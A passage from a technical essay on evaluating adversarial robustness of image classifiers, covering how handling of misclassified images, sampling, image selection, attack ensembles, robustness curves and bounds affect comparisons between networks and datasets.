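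Dividing by the number of pixels exaggerates the L2 difference. NASNet usually takes images of 331 × 331 pixels and AlexNet 227 × 227, so the division lowers NASNet's score 2.1 times as much as AlexNet's. Without the division, AlexNet's L2 distance would be about 3 times NASNet's, close to the ratio in L∞. Dividing by √d, the appropriate correction for L2, would give a ratio between 4 and 5.

The fit also uses only six of the 18 networks: AlexNet, VGG 16, VGG 19, ResNet-v2-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. Su and colleagues chose them because they lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network is both more accurate and more robust. The more accurate of any two networks on the frontier must therefore be the less robust. This choice of networks guarantees that the fit slopes downward, so only its steepness and logarithmic shape are findings.

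Low accuracy did not guarantee robustness. MobileNet-0.50-160 was 59.1 percent accurate, about the same as AlexNet, but was among the easiest networks to fool. Networks of the same family had similar distances even when their sizes differed, so Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than size. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were slightly more robust in L∞.

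### Why the study needed a repeat on 327 images

Excluding each network's errors gives every network a different test set. At the published accuracies, AlexNet's average would cover about 569 of the 1,000 images, NASNet's about 827 and the smallest MobileNet's about 415. NASNet's average includes many images that AlexNet got wrong. If those images lie close to NASNet's decision boundary, they lower its average, whereas misclassifying them does not lower AlexNet's.

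This could produce a trade-off between accuracy and robustness where none exists. Suppose network A labels 600 of 1,000 images correctly, and network B labels those 600 and 200 more correctly. Both networks have a distance of 1.0 on the shared 600, and B has a distance of 0.2 on the extra 200. Every mislabelled image lies 0.2 from the boundary of the wrong label it received.

| Rule for the average | Network A | Network B |
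|---|---|---|
| Exclude each network's own errors | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Use only images that both label correctly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Count errors as zero distance | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Measure from the predicted label, right or wrong | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The first rule makes A look more robust, the third makes B look more robust, and the other two make them equal.

Su and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly. This overlap is large, so the networks mostly agree on which images are easy. If they made their mistakes independently, all 18 would be right on only about 2 images in 1,000. The overlap could be at most about 415 images, the number that the least accurate network gets right.

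Su and colleagues report that the repeat showed the same trends and supported the same conclusions as the main experiment. In the L2 formula, halving the error rate lowered the distance by 6.2 millionths, compared with 7.6 in the main experiment. The trade-off is therefore not due only to giving each network its own test set. They published scatter plots and fitted lines but no ranking, so the repeat supports the general order from AlexNet to NASNet but doesn't show whether networks with similar distances swapped places. The L∞ formula for the repeat is identical to the one for least likely targets in the main experiment, which may be a copying error.

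In the repeat, the L2 formula gives AlexNet 9.7 millionths on images that every network labels correctly, compared with 11.7 millionths in the main experiment. This is unexpected because those images should be farther from the boundary. The fitted line need not pass through AlexNet's own measurement, so the drop may not be real.

### What errors do to a comparison between datasets

The rule for misclassified images matters more in comparisons between datasets because the error rates are so different. Let e be the error rate and D the average distance over correctly labelled images. If misclassified images count as distance zero, the average over all images is (1 − e) · D. This is 0.99 D at 1 percent error and 0.69 D at 31 percent.

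Other papers also give misclassified images a distance of zero. For example, the robustness curves of Scionis and colleagues start at the network's ordinary accuracy when ε is 0, because an image that is already misclassified needs no change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead measure from the predicted label, so a misclassified image adds a positive distance to their average, though probably a small one. The table shows the effect of each rule at the error rates of three of their networks, assuming that misclassified images are on average half as far from the boundary as the others.

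| Network | Error rate | Errors excluded | Distance from predicted label | Errors count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 1.00 D | 0.995 D | 0.99 D |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 31.3% | 1.00 D | 0.84 D | 0.69 D |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 42.6% | 1.00 D | 0.79 D | 0.57 D |

Counting misclassified images as zero distortion instead of excluding them raises the ratio of LeNet's average to GoogLeNet's by a factor of 1.44, and the ratio of LeNet's average to CaffeNet's by a factor of 1.7. These factors are small compared with the hundredfold ratio in the DeepFool scores, but not compared with the ratios of 1.6 to 4 that remain when distortions are not divided by image length.

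Excluding errors also treats the datasets unequally because it removes 1 percent of the digits but almost a third of the photographs, and the remaining photographs are probably the easier ones. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence for this in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. For each ImageNet image, they divided the network's second-highest probability by its highest. A ratio near 1 means the network almost chose another label. The ratio correlated at about −0.6 with the L2 size of the change needed, so images that a network nearly gets wrong tend to need smaller changes. An ImageNet average that excludes errors therefore covers a more favourable selection of images than the MNIST average beside it.

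Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 average counts the 20 percent of images that the network got wrong as zero, while their ImageNet average excludes errors. Excluding the errors raises the CIFAR-10 distance for the easiest target from 0.17 to 0.17 / 0.80 = 0.21, which matches the 0.209 that Chen and colleagues later measured on correctly classified images. The ImageNet distance of 0.32 is then 1.5 times the CIFAR-10 distance instead of 1.9 times. Counting errors as zero on both datasets also gives 1.5, because Inception v3's accuracy in Su and colleagues' list, 78 percent, is close to the CIFAR-10 network's 80 percent.

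### Averages over successful attacks

Some averages also leave out images on which the attack failed. Carlini and Wagner ran the fast gradient method with random targets and averaged the L∞ distances of only the successful attempts. The last column gives the average for their own attack, which always succeeded.

| Dataset | Fast gradient: distance | Fast gradient: success | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
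|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.26 | 42% | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.029 | 51% | 0.013 |
| ImageNet | 0.064 | 2% | 0.006 |

The 0.26 average on MNIST leaves out the 58 percent of attempts that never reached the target label. No L∞ change can exceed 1, so counting every failure as 1 would raise the average to 0.42 × 0.26 + 0.58 = 0.69. The ImageNet figure is based on about 20 images. ImageNet appears about twice as robust as CIFAR-10 under the fast gradient method, but about half as robust under the attack that always succeeds.

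When the average covers only successful attacks, a better attack can produce a larger average. Suppose one attack fools the model on half the images at a distance of 0.1 and fails on the rest, while another fools it on the same half at 0.1 and on the rest at 0.3. The first attack averages 0.1 and the second 0.2, although the second is never worse. An average over successes therefore needs to be reported with the success rate, and two such averages are hard to compare unless both rates are close to 100 percent.

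The success rate can't replace the distance either. Su and colleagues also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack and required the target label's score to exceed every other label's by a wide margin. Its success rate on MobileNet-0.50-160 was then close to zero, even though small changes fool this network. Networks produce scores on different scales, so the same margin is much harder to reach on some of them.

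### How many images are enough

If the distances have standard deviation s, the standard error of their mean over n randomly chosen images is s/√n. In the table, s is assumed to be 60 percent of the mean.

| Images | Standard error, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0% |
| 327 | 3.3% |
| 500 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.8% |

About 95 percent of samples give a mean within two standard errors of the true one. With 100 images, as in the CLEVER tests on ImageNet, two standard errors amount to 12 percent of the mean. For random targets, the average attack distances of the three networks in those tests differed by less than 10 percent, which is too little to rank them if each average came from a separate sample.

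Comparing networks on the same images is more precise, because an unusually easy sample raises all their averages together. If two networks' distances have a correlation of 0.8 across images, the standard error of their difference is 3.8 percent over 100 shared images, compared with 8.5 percent for separate samples. Su and colleagues' repeat uses the same images for every network, which partly makes up for having few images. Two datasets cannot share images, so a comparison between them includes the full error of both averages.

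The sampling error of robust accuracy has a bound that doesn't depend on the spread of the distances. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of values within fixed limits. A robust loss measured on 5,000 random images is within about 0.02 of its true value with 99 percent probability. The same formula gives a margin of 0.05 for 1,000 images and 0.16 for 100.

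Ozbulak and colleagues tested the effect of sampling by drawing 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each from the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven networks all classified correctly. They used transfer attacks, which build the altered image on one network and test it on another, so the distances are larger than minimal distortions. When they attacked AlexNet with PGD images built on another network, the success rate ranged from 28.1 to 40.4 percent across the samples, with an average of 34.2 percent. The mean L2 distance ranged from 7.15 to 8.50, with an average of 7.52.

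They conclude that random sampling can lead to conflicting results, but these ranges compare the most extreme of 10,000 draws. For a success rate of 34 percent, the standard error with 1,000 images is 1.5 percentage points, so the highest and lowest of 10,000 draws should be about 12 points apart, as they were. Two random draws would typically differ by about 2 points. Random samples of 1,000 images are therefore large enough to detect large differences between datasets, but not small ones between networks.

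### Mean or median

Adversarial distances can't be negative, and a few images usually have very large ones, so the mean tends to exceed the median. If the logarithms of the distances are normally distributed and the standard deviation is again 60 percent of the mean, the mean is 17 percent larger than the median. Comparing one paper's mean with another's median would include this difference.

The median is less sensitive than the mean to poor searches. If an attack returns ten times the true distance on 1 percent of images, the mean rises by 9 percent and the median hardly changes. The median can also include failed attacks, by treating their distances as larger than any successful attack's, as long as more than half of the attacks succeed. The fast gradient method succeeds on 42 percent of MNIST images, which is slightly too few.

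Misclassified images also affect the median. If their distances count as zero, GoogLeNet's median over all test images is the 27th percentile of the distances for the images it labels correctly. The smallest MobileNet mislabels 58.5 percent of images, so its median would be zero no matter how robust it was on the rest.

### Images that resist attacks

Standard errors assume a random sample, but some researchers choose images that their networks classify well. To examine the effect, Pestana and colleagues compared five random sets of 5,000 ImageNet validation images with two sets of the same size on which networks did unusually well or badly, in *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space* (2020). The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy, with the fast gradient method at an L∞ size of 0.01.

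| Images | No attack | Fast gradient method | Share of correct images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random sets | 74.8–77.0% | 6.7–8.0% | 9–10% |
| "Best" set | 96.9% | 18.4% | 19% |
| "Worst" set | 73.7% | 4.8% | 7% |

Accuracy under attack is nearly the same on the random sets but more than twice as high on the "best" set. Dividing by the accuracy without an attack doesn't correct for this, because the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack is also twice as large. The "worst" set is harder to spot from accuracy without an attack, which is only one to three points lower than on the random sets. Under PGD, a stronger attack, accuracy fell to 0.1 percent or less on all seven sets, so the choice of images mattered mainly when the attack was weak.

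A more extreme selection of images also makes a difference under PGD. In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) started with about a million Flickr photographs, 1,000 for each ImageNet class. DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 all labelled 434,337 of them correctly. Only 15,554 of these, or 3.6 percent, kept their correct label on all three networks under PGD at an L∞ size of 0.01.

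ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 score almost 100 percent on these robust images at that size, as expected, since both were used to select them. VGG was not used in the selection, so it is a fairer test. Its accuracy under the same attack was about 54 percent on the robust images, compared with less than 1 percent on random ImageNet images. MobileNet, ShuffleNet and MNASNet, which were also not used in the selection, reached between 41 and 58 percent. Resistance to attack therefore depends partly on the image, and this holds across different networks.

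Robust images can make a defence look effective when it does little. Pestana and colleagues tested BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of transformations to each image before classification. It raised VGG's accuracy under PGD by about one point, from 54.3 to 55.4 percent on the robust images and from 0 to 1.1 percent on a set of non-robust images.

The robust images also differ from ordinary ImageNet images in content. They tend to have smoother textures, and 396 of the 1,000 classes have no robust image. Differences in source and class mix therefore also affect the comparison with random ImageNet images. Researchers can keep the class mix even by drawing the same number of images from every class, as Wang did in 2026 with five validation images per class, 5,000 in total. They still have to draw the images within each class at random, because a class can contain both easy and difficult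 photographs.

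## Attack ensembles and robustness curves in place of one average distance

Choosing test images at random makes an average distance more precise, but the attack used to measure the distances may still have missed smaller changes. Running several attacks on each image and keeping the smallest distance reduces this problem. An average also replaces hundreds of different distances with one number, which plotting the whole robustness curve avoids. Scionis and colleagues combined the two methods in 2026 and tested 30 networks trained to resist attacks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet.

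### Curves that cross

The minimal adversarial distortions of the test images determine the whole robustness curve, and two networks with the same mean distortion can have curves that cross. Suppose two networks, P and Q, both label the same four images correctly.

| Image | Distance for P | Distance for Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.4 |

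Counting the distances above each ε gives the two curves.

| ε | Robust accuracy of P | Robust accuracy of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 25% |

P resists small changes better and Q resists large ones better.

Risse and colleagues found such crossings among published CIFAR-10 networks of one small design. The table converts their L∞ error rates to robust accuracy.

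| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in L1 and L∞ together | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training produced the best of these four networks at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Curves can also cross many times. For any two finite lists of ε values with none in common, Risse and colleagues construct data and two classifiers, one more robust at every value on the first list and the other at every value on the second. Yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers they checked from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results at only one ε.

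Unlike an average distance, a robustness curve can also show that a network was trained against perturbations of one particular size ε. The curves of two networks trained to resist L∞ changes of 0.1, one on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST, both bend near 0.1. Risse and colleagues read this as a possible sign of overfitting to that size.

Two robustness curves can cross in one norm and not in another. For a linear classifier with two labels, switching from L∞ to L2 only stretches the curve, because every L2 distance is the same multiple of the corresponding L∞ distance. But that multiple depends on the classifier's weights, so the curves of two classifiers can stretch by different amounts.

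### Attacks built to find the minimum

PGD searches for a change of size at most ε that makes the classifier wrong, so each point on the curve needs a new run. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that does so, and one run gives robust accuracy at every ε. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attacks are early examples of minimum-norm attacks.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, warned that existing attacks "sometimes drastically overestimate" the minimum distortion. Their attack, FAB, builds on DeepFool's idea of treating the decision boundary as flat near the current image, but differs from DeepFool in four ways.

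1. It finds the nearest point on this flat boundary that is also a valid image, whereas DeepFool ignores the pixel limits and then clips the result.
2. It does this from both the current image and the original one, and moves to a weighted average of the two points. This keeps the search close to the original.
3. After reaching a wrong label, it goes a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there.
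4. It can restart from a random point at half the best distance found so far.

The two-pixel example with the margin 0.4 − u − 5v² shows why restarts matter. FAB's first run would stop at a distance of about 0.4, as DeepFool did, although the minimum is 0.26. If a restart begins at u = 0.12 and v = 0.16, which is 0.2 from the original image, the slope in v is 1.6, and a single step reaches a wrong label at a distance of about 0.28.

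*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces FMN, an attack that keeps the change to the image inside a ball and adjusts the ball's radius. Each round takes a gradient step towards a wrong label and pulls the change back into the ball. The radius then shrinks by a small percentage if the image is misclassified and grows by a small percentage if it is not. These percentages decrease over the run, so the search settles near the decision boundary.

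FMN extends an L2 attack by Rony and colleagues to L0, L1 and L∞. The older attack rescales every change to the full radius, which hinders the search in norms that favour changing few pixels. Pintor and colleagues report that, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FMN finds smaller changes faster than existing attacks in L0, L1 and L∞, and performs comparably in L2.

### The attack frontier

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why published tests of attacks are hard to trust. Papers use different networks and measures, software libraries contain unchecked copies of attacks, and some attacks receive far more computation than others. The paper's benchmark, AttackBench, limits every attack to the same number of queries (forward or backward passes through the network). It covers 102 attacks, counting different implementations separately, on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet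 networks.

AttackBench compares each attack with the attack frontier, the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found for each image. Let ε_min be the largest of these frontier distances for a given network. Let A_a be the area under the curve that attack a produces between 0 and ε_min, and A* the area under the frontier's curve. With ρ(0) as the network's ordinary accuracy, the Attack Optimality Index (AOI) is

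AOI = (ρ(0) · ε_min − A_a) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − A*).

It is 1 when the attack matches the frontier's curve at every ε. The table applies the formula to two attacks on network P.

| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mean distance | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.400 |
| Area up to 0.6 | 0.425 | 0.475 | 0.400 |
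| AOI | 87.5% | 62.5% | 100% |

Neither attack is best on every image, so keeping the smaller distance for each image beats both. Attack 1 has the higher AOI even though its mean distance is larger, because the area stops at 0.6 and the 0.9 on image 4 counts as only 0.6. A high AOI therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate average distance.

A few attacks did consistently well in AttackBench, including the L2 attack by Rony and colleagues and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Performance also depended on the software library, with APGD reaching an optimality of 90.9 percent on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26 percent in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. Results published under the same attack name may therefore come from searches of very different strength.

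### Ensembles compared with AutoAttack

The usual test for defences is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes one version of FAB and two versions of APGD. The public leaderboard RobustBench is based on it. AutoAttack checks only whether the classifier mislabels some input within a single value of ε, and it does not show how close it came to the best possible attack.

Scionis and colleagues built ensembles from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and a new minimum-norm version of APGD. They could run an attack once, restart it from up to five random points if the method allowed it, or target each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn. Any wrong label counted as a success, even if the attack was targeting a different one.

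They first ran the whole pool on 17 of the 30 networks. A greedy procedure then started with no attacks and repeatedly added the queries that raised the average AOI most per query. This gave ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image for each norm. They tested these ensembles on the 13 held-out networks, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per network. The average AOI on these networks differed by less than 0.4 percentage points from the average on the first 17.

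The table gives the number of held-out networks on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack, first over the whole curve and then at the usual ε for the dataset and norm.

| Norm | Whole curve: 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 queries | Usual ε: 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 / 12 / 13 | 2 / 7 / 10 |
| L2 | 12 / 12 / 12 | 13 / 13 / 13 |
| L∞ | 9 / 10 / 10 | 4 / 5 / 5 |

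At the usual ε, the largest ensemble reduced robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack in L2 and 0.6 points more in L1. In L∞, AutoAttack reduced it by 0.2 points more than the ensemble. Most of these defences trained on L∞ and most earlier research studied it, so there was less room for improvement.

The whole-curve comparison is less exact because Scionis and colleagues had to run AutoAttack at ten values of ε for each network and join the results with straight lines. Where the real curve falls below those lines, AutoAttack's AOI is too low. However, AutoAttack's 192 to 7,006 queries per image on the held-out networks cover only one ε, while an ensemble's queries cover all values of ε.

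AutoAttack has no L0 version to compare with, but the largest L0 ensemble reached an AOI of 98.1 to 99.8 percent on the held-out networks. All the attacks in the pool rely on gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that their ensembles do not faithfully test defences that hide or distort gradients.

### An attack that falls further short on one dataset

If an attack overestimated every distance by 20 percent, the ratio between two datasets would stay the same, but the ratio changes when the percentage error differs between them. Suppose the true average distance is 1.0 on both datasets, and the attack finds 1.1 on one and 1.6 on the other. The classifier on the second dataset then looks 45 percent more robust only because the search was worse there.

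The results for the held-out networks show a pattern of this kind. The table averages the published AOI values by dataset.

| Norm | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, ImageNet | Largest ensemble, CIFAR-10 | Largest ensemble, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| L2 | 98.0% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| L∞ | 99.5% | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

In L2, AutoAttack falls about twice as far short of the frontier on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. The gap is also larger on ImageNet at the usual ε, where no interpolation is involved. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was on average 0.7 points higher than under the largest ensemble on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points higher on ImageNet. In L∞, the ensemble was the weaker method, and its gap was also larger on ImageNet, at 0.4 points compared with 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

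To see what this does to an average, one can rearrange the formula for the AOI. An attack overestimates the area under the frontier's curve by the fraction

(1 − AOI) · (R − 1),

where R is the largest frontier distance divided by the average over correctly labelled images. If R is 5 on both datasets, AutoAttack's L2 area is 8 percent too large on CIFAR-10 and 17 percent too large on ImageNet. ImageNet would then look about 8 percent more robust relative to CIFAR-10 than it should. The error from a badly implemented attack is much larger. With the same R, an AOI of 90.9 percent makes the area 36 percent too large, and an AOI of 26 percent makes it almost four times too large.

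A single attack's error can also differ a lot between datasets. In the SuperDeepFool tests, Carlini and Wagner's attack overestimated the median distance by a larger factor on the ImageNet network than on the CIFAR-10 network. Using it on both would inflate the ratio of the ImageNet median to the CIFAR-10 median by a factor of almost 1.8.

Even equal AOI values would not rule out such a bias, because the index measures the gap to the best attack in the pool, not to the true minimum. The pool may search ImageNet less thoroughly. Its targeted runs aim at nine wrong labels, which is all of them on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. Each run is also limited to 1,000 queries on both datasets, although an ImageNet image has many more values to adjust.

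### Ranking defences without choosing ε

Leaderboards rank defences by robust accuracy at one ε. When Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten values of ε, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in L2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places in L∞. They found only one pair of L∞ robustness curves that cross above the usual ε. Most of the L∞ changes therefore probably happen at smaller ε, where accuracy on unperturbed images affects the ranking more.

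To avoid choosing an ε, they propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). It compares each network with the defence frontier, which takes the largest distance that any network in the pool reached on each image. If A(f) is the area under network f's curve and A_def the area under the defence frontier's curve, both measured up to the ε at which the defence frontier reaches zero, then

DOI(f) = A(f) / A_def.

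For P and Q, the largest distances on the four images are 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.55. Both networks have an area of 0.4, so both have a DOI of 73 percent.

The two scores are equal because the DOI is a rescaled average distance. No network's distance exceeds the largest distance on the defence frontier, so the area under a network's curve is its mean distance, with misclassified images counted as zero. The DOI divides this area by A_def, which is the same for the whole pool, so it ranks networks exactly as their average distances do and hides the same crossings. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show whether a defence is stronger at small or large changes, and they advise checking the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

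The ranking also depends heavily on the norm. The CIFAR-10 network with the best L∞ score (87.7 percent) was trained on L∞ attacks and scored only 54.2 percent in L2 and 25.5 percent in L1. The network with the best L1 score (81.9 percent) was trained on L1 attacks and scored 43.3 percent in L∞.

DOI scores are even harder to compare between datasets. The best L2 score is 82.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and 86.3 percent on ImageNet. Each score is the network's average distance as a percentage of the average the pool would reach using the best network for each image. If every ImageNet network became twice as robust, both averages would double and every ImageNet score would stay the same.

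The scores also depend on which networks are in the pool. Suppose a third network with a distance of 0.8 on every image joins P and Q. The defence frontier's mean rises from 0.55 to 0.825, and P's DOI falls from 73 to 48 percent although P hasn't changed. The CIFAR-10 pool includes four networks trained on L2 attacks, while all ten ImageNet networks were trained on L∞ attacks. Adding an ImageNet network trained on L2 attacks could raise the L2 frontier and lower the other networks' scores.

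A network's score also depends on the size of the pool. If every network's distances were independent normal draws with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, each would have an expected score of about 68 percent in a pool of ten and 64 percent in a pool of twenty. Scionis and colleagues have published a fixed pool so that new defences on the same dataset are compared with the same frontier, but this does not put two datasets on a common scale.

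The undivided curves restore the scale, along with the effects of image size, contrast and the separation between classes. Robust accuracy at the usual ε cannot replace these curves, because the usual ε differs between datasets. In L2 it is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet, and in L∞ it is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

### Upper and lower bounds together

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save computation when comparing two defences on the same images. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below the established defence's curve after 12,000, one can reject the new defence, because further queries can only lower its curve. This shows which defence scores better in their test, but doesn't prove which is more robust, because a stronger attack might lower the established defence's curve below the new one's. Proving that the established defence is more robust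 requires an upper bound for the new defence that lies below a lower bound for the established one.

In 2024, Siedel and colleagues proposed reporting adversarial distance with both a lower and an upper bound. These bounds can also be used to compare datasets. If the first dataset's true average lies between l₁ and u₁ and the second's between l₂ and u₂, the ratio of the first average to the second lies between l₁/u₂ and u₁/l₂. The table gives this range for three invented examples, all with bounds of 0.7 and 1.4 for the first dataset.

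| Bounds for the second dataset | Ratio from attacks alone | Range of the true ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 7.0 | 3.5 to 28 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 to 7.0 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 to 14 |

In the first two rows, the first dataset has the larger average, though by an uncertain factor. In the third row, either could be larger. On small MNIST networks, the best certified bound was less than half the exact minimum. Bounds that loose could show which dataset has the larger average only if the attack averages differed by more than a factor of two.

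### Directions beyond the nearest one

Even an exact minimal distortion describes only the nearest point of the decision boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how close the boundary comes in other directions. For each image, they searched for the smallest L2 change that produced a wrong label, then repeatedly for the smallest such change at right angles to all the earlier ones, for up to 50 directions. They used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and 500 MNIST digits that the networks labelled correctly.

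The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks when the attacker can use only the first direction or only the tenth.

| Dataset | Size of the change (L2) | First direction | Tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST | 2 | 1.8% | 93.6% |
| MNIST | 4 | 0% | 32.7% |

The sizes 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on MNIST do almost equal damage in the first direction, so they roughly correct for MNIST's larger distances. In the tenth direction, the CIFAR-10 network still fails on most images, while the MNIST network classifies most correctly. Adversarially trained networks show the same contrast. At a size of 2 on CIFAR-10, accuracy rises from 2.7 percent in the first direction to 17.3 percent in the tenth. At a size of 4 on MNIST, it rises from 0.6 to 80.2 percent.

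Apart from pixel limits, a linear classifier with ten labels would have no tenth perpendicular adversarial direction. Its nine score gaps depend on at most nine independent directions, and a change perpendicular to all of them leaves every gap unchanged. The boundary around a CIFAR-10 photograph is therefore more complex than nine flat surfaces. Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random directions between the perpendicular ones in each set and found that the boundary was usually close there too, so the adversarial changes aren't confined to isolated directions.

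The ratio of two minimal distortions does not reflect how many directions from an image lead to a wrong label. An attacker with full access to the network needs only the nearest such direction, but a change made without that access is more likely to succeed if there are many.

Pixel limits may partly explain the contrast between the datasets. A black background cannot get darker, and 90 percent of the boundary points in sets of six directions around MNIST digits lay outside the range of valid images. The search found 50 directions for every photograph but fewer than 30 for more than 95 percent of the digits. The first and tenth columns for MNIST may therefore cover different images, so the size of the contrast is less certain than its sign.
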